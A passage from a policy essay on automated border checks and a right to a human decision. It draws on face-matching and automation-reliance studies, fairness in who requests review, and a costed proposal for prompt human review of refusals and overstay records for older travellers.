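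Jeremias Adams-Prassl, a law professor at Oxford, goes further than Huq in one respect. *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026) considers the aims behind Article 22 of the GDPR, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that the right "has failed on all counts" and that the law should protect human agency by other means. Adams-Prassl's earlier *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025) outlines what these could be. People affected by a system would help to shape it before use and could challenge individual decisions afterwards, and somebody would regularly review the system's overall effects.

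At a border, people in their eighties would test a kiosk before the government bought it, travellers could contest their overstay records, and the authority would publish failures by age. This testing would probably prevent more trouble than any right to a human decision, because most of what goes wrong at a kiosk is not a decision.

"Failed on all counts" overstates how completely Adams-Prassl rejects the right. Adams-Prassl mainly objects to a single rule for everything from loans to health care. The outline leaves room for bans on automating specific decisions, and an EU directive already requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an online platform. The Schengen Borders Code has a similar rule for refusals of entry. Someone who defends the right at borders could accept nearly all of this.

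Another objection is that human and machine decisions are hard to tell apart. *The right to human decision*, the 2026 machine-learning paper, argues that the boundary is not always clear and that teams of people and AI will blur it further. A border guard may see a face-match score, a day count and a database warning before speaking to the traveller. If the guard then refuses entry, it is hard to say how much of the decision was the guard's own.

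Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, draws a different conclusion from the same difficulty. It warns that if software sorts people before a human formally decides, they may lose the human judgement that Article 22 promises. On this view, the law should require closer scrutiny of the human's role, as the EU guidelines on Article 22 already do. The result will sometimes be unclear, but courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable".

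### How well officers match faces

The disagreement about accuracy can be tested on a basic task at passport control, deciding whether a face and a photo belong to the same person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 staff of the Sydney passport office at their own desks. Students handed over a coded card, which brought up either their own photo or that of a similar-looking student. The officers had ten seconds to decide.

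The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photos and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones. Long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits. The test was in some ways easier than real work, because the valid photos were only a few days old and the researchers had few lookalikes to choose from.

In another part of the study, 27 officers and 38 students compared pairs of photos taken at least about two years apart. Together, they were right only 71% of the time when both photos showed the same person, compared with 89% when the photos showed different people. People checking an older passport photo may therefore tend to doubt a genuine traveller. Guards at a real desk can also ask questions and examine the passport, so they should wrongly reject far fewer than 29% of genuine travellers.

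Even so, current software is probably better than most guards at matching faces to passport photos. A modern e-gate may be more likely than an unaided guard to recognise a traveller whose face has changed since her passport photo was taken.

People's poor performance at matching faces also gives governments a security argument against a manual route. Suppose 1,000 impostors try an e-gate that accepts 0.1% of them. One gets through, and the other 999 go to a guard. If the guard accepts 14% of them, about 140 more get in. An impostor who could choose would skip the gate. The 14% comes from a test in which about half of the cards were fraudulent, so it may not hold at a border, where impostors are rare. But the risk is a reason to give guards at staffed desks matching software too. Travellers could then avoid the kiosk, but software would still compare their faces, which would not satisfy someone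 who objects to face recognition itself.

Choosing better officers would also help. In the Sydney tests, some people scored 100% and others below 70%. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, gave people the harder task of finding a passport applicant among eight similar faces that software had picked from a database. Students were wrong on more than half of the adult faces. The 24 ordinary passport staff did no better than untrained people, but seven specialist examiners scored 20 percentage points higher. The study tested only seven specialists, who had been selected as well as trained, so it does not show that training an ordinary guard would achieve the same.

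### What people do with a machine's advice

A reviewer usually knows what the machine decided, and this affects their judgement. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with a label from a fictitious computer system. The label was correct for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People did worse when the label was wrong, even when the researchers had told them to ignore it.

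Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 American adults with no particular expertise. The participants saw 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. After each pair they gave an answer, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 65.3% |
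| People with the system's advice | 78.9% |
| The system alone | 92.3% |

The advice helped, but the participants would have done better to accept all of it. They were about as likely to change their minds for bad advice as for good. They switched to the system's answer in 1,513 of the 9,288 trials where it was right (16%), and gave up a correct answer to follow it in 138 of the 774 where it was wrong (18%). They followed the system most often when they had only been guessing.

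Short viewing times made people less accurate and more likely to change their answers. They did not clearly make people accept more of the system's mistakes, but the system made only two mistakes in each condition, too few to rule out such an effect.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people received advice that was 95% accurate. Their average accuracy was below 95%, but a few reached 100% by accepting the correct advice and catching every error. People who trusted the system more than themselves gained most from it. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024), participants saw the real output of a system that made no mistakes on the photos used. Only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, which is closer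 to conditions at a real border. None of the participants matched the system's perfect score.

These results weaken the case for having a guard double-check a good face matcher by looking at the same two photos. They are much less relevant to the overstay dispute, where the reviewer must decide whether to believe a boarding pass or bank statement that the software never had. Nobody appears to have tested border guards on that task. The experiments on machine advice also mostly used members of the public, who had no training and could not speak to the person in the photo.

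Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that people are unable to do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm algorithms cause. Green proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The plan would then need public review and approval. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in a new wave of American policies, but disputes the assumption that it preserves accountability.

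Green's criticism applies to a government that buys a dubious system and puts a guard beside it to reassure people. It is a weaker objection to a traveller's right to present her own evidence, which is meant to correct one record rather than to show that the whole system is sound. But the two are easy to confuse, and a minister could cite the traveller's right to a review as a reason not to fix the missing exits.

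### Bias, and who asks for a review

Huq's sentencing example is the best evidence here that human discretion can increase unequal treatment, but it concerns judges and race. There seems to be no comparable study of border guards and age. Guards' discretion could harm or help older travellers. A guard might assume that a confused traveller is hiding something, or might let an elderly woman through without the questions he would ask a 30-year-old.

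Coglianese argues that designers can in principle correct a machine's bias mathematically, while bias in people can be very hard to remove. That is an advantage only if somebody measures the machine's bias. Border authorities could also compare guards' decisions by the traveller's age, though perhaps no single guard refuses enough people for a pattern to show.

A right that people must claim raises another problem of fairness. Huq thinks that wealth, knowledge and social class are likely to predict who appeals, but he offers this as a plausible assumption, without data. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, identify cost, lack of time and not knowing one's rights as barriers to challenging automated decisions in court. They also report a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against the removal of content or a similar decision. Many of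 them had trouble, as some platforms did not explain how to start an appeal and some never answered.

All of these people used social media, so they had more digital practice than many older travellers. A traveller who does not go online could do worse if they can appeal only through a web form.

The size of the gap depends mainly on who asks for a review, even if reviewers treat everyone alike. Suppose the EES wrongly lists 500 people who are confident with such procedures and 500 who are not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second ask for a review, and reviewers correct 80% of the cases they see, they will clear 160 confident people and 40 others. If reviewers check every case without being asked, they will clear 400 in each group. These rates are invented, but the example shows why an automatic review may matter more to older people than a generous right of appeal.

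### Three travellers

The arguments look different when applied to the problems of three travellers: the woman of 72 whose fingerprints failed five times in Rome; Carmen, 79, who cannot complete her UK permit application; and the British woman of 78 whose exit record is missing.

| | Help from a person | A person instead of the machine | A later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints that will not scan | Useful if she pressed badly, useless if the skin is worn | Solves most of the problem | Little to review, since nobody refused her |
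| An unfinished online application | Solves it if the helper can submit the form | Useful only if she can apply by telephone or on paper | Nothing to review |
| A false overstay | Helps her find her evidence | No use if the guard only reads the same record | Solves it if it is quick and the reviewer accepts her evidence |

The woman in Rome needs a guard who has the authority to switch to the face check and record an exemption, not one who is good at judging fingerprints. The experiments on face matching suggest that the guard should let software compare her face. Opting out would help her most if she could do it before joining the kiosk queue. A later review could still help, but only by getting her an exemption that spares her the same failures on her next trip.

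A right to a human decision would do almost nothing for Carmen. Even if a British official personally decided every ETA application, she would still be stuck at the passport scan. She needs a person to help her with the form. Huq, Coglianese and their opponents mostly argue about what happens after a case reaches the decision-maker, and Carmen's never does. If she finds out at check-in that she has no permit, a human decision could save her trip only if it came very quickly.

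The woman with the missing exit record has the best claim to a human decision. Sending her to a staffed desk does not help her if the guard accepts the 124 days as fact. She needs someone to look at her evidence and correct the file in time for her to take her holiday, rather than on appeal months later.

### What a workable right would specify

A right to a human decision at the border would meet the main objections only if it specified several details that general promises of human review leave open. The following proposal sets out those details, but no country is known to have tested all of it.

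A person should examine the case before a refusal, a recorded overstay or an entry ban takes effect, whether or not the traveller asks. EU law has a precedent for this. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about the surveillance of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a person must re-examine any positive result of the automated analysis before the authorities take a measure against someone. At the border, a kiosk should call a guard after three failed scans. A traveller who knows that her prints do not scan should be able to go straight to the desk without medical proof.

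The time limit should apply to the traveller's wait rather than to the review itself, because a limit on the review could encourage guards to accept the machine's answer just to finish. Thirty minutes would be a reasonable maximum wait for a guard after a failed scan. For a departing passenger who arrived in good time, the review should also finish before her gate closes. Whenever flights are leaving, airline check-in staff need to be able to phone an official who can search for a missing permit and approve boarding. Managers could ignore these limits on a busy day if there were no penalty, so the authority should pay for a new ticket if its delay makes someone miss a flight.

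The reviewer needs the **authority to correct the error**. The guard should be able to record a fingerprint exemption, accept ordinary proof of travel, correct the EES file and remove the warning during the same visit. The guard should also be able to ask the airline whether the passenger boarded. If the guard upholds a refusal, a second official who took no part in that decision should review it before the traveller has to leave. Asking the second official to form a view before seeing the first result might reduce deference. But Hua's participants answered before they saw the machine's advice and still followed many of its mistakes, so the official needs to see the traveller's evidence as well as the information on the guard's screen.

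Travellers should receive the information on paper, in large print and in a language they understand. It should include what the system found, which evidence could disprove it, who decided and how to challenge the decision by post. "No exit recorded after your entry at Málaga on 1 May" is much more useful than "possible overstay", because the traveller then knows which boarding pass to look for. The authority should also publish how many cases it reviewed, how often the reviewer changed the result and how long people waited, all broken down by age. Those figures would allow the kind of institutional checking that Huq, Green and Adams-Prassl favour.

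As for **cost**, the traveller should pay nothing and should not need a lawyer or a certified copy of her passport. Reviewing refusals would cost states little. Guards using the EES refused just over 27,000 people in its first six months. If a second official spent 20 minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 9,000 hours across 29 countries and cost €360,000 at an assumed €40 an hour. Prompt help after failed scans would cost far more. If 5% of 26 million arrivals needed a guard for two extra minutes, that would take about 43,000 hours, and the guards would have to be on duty at the busiest times, when they are also needed at every other queue.
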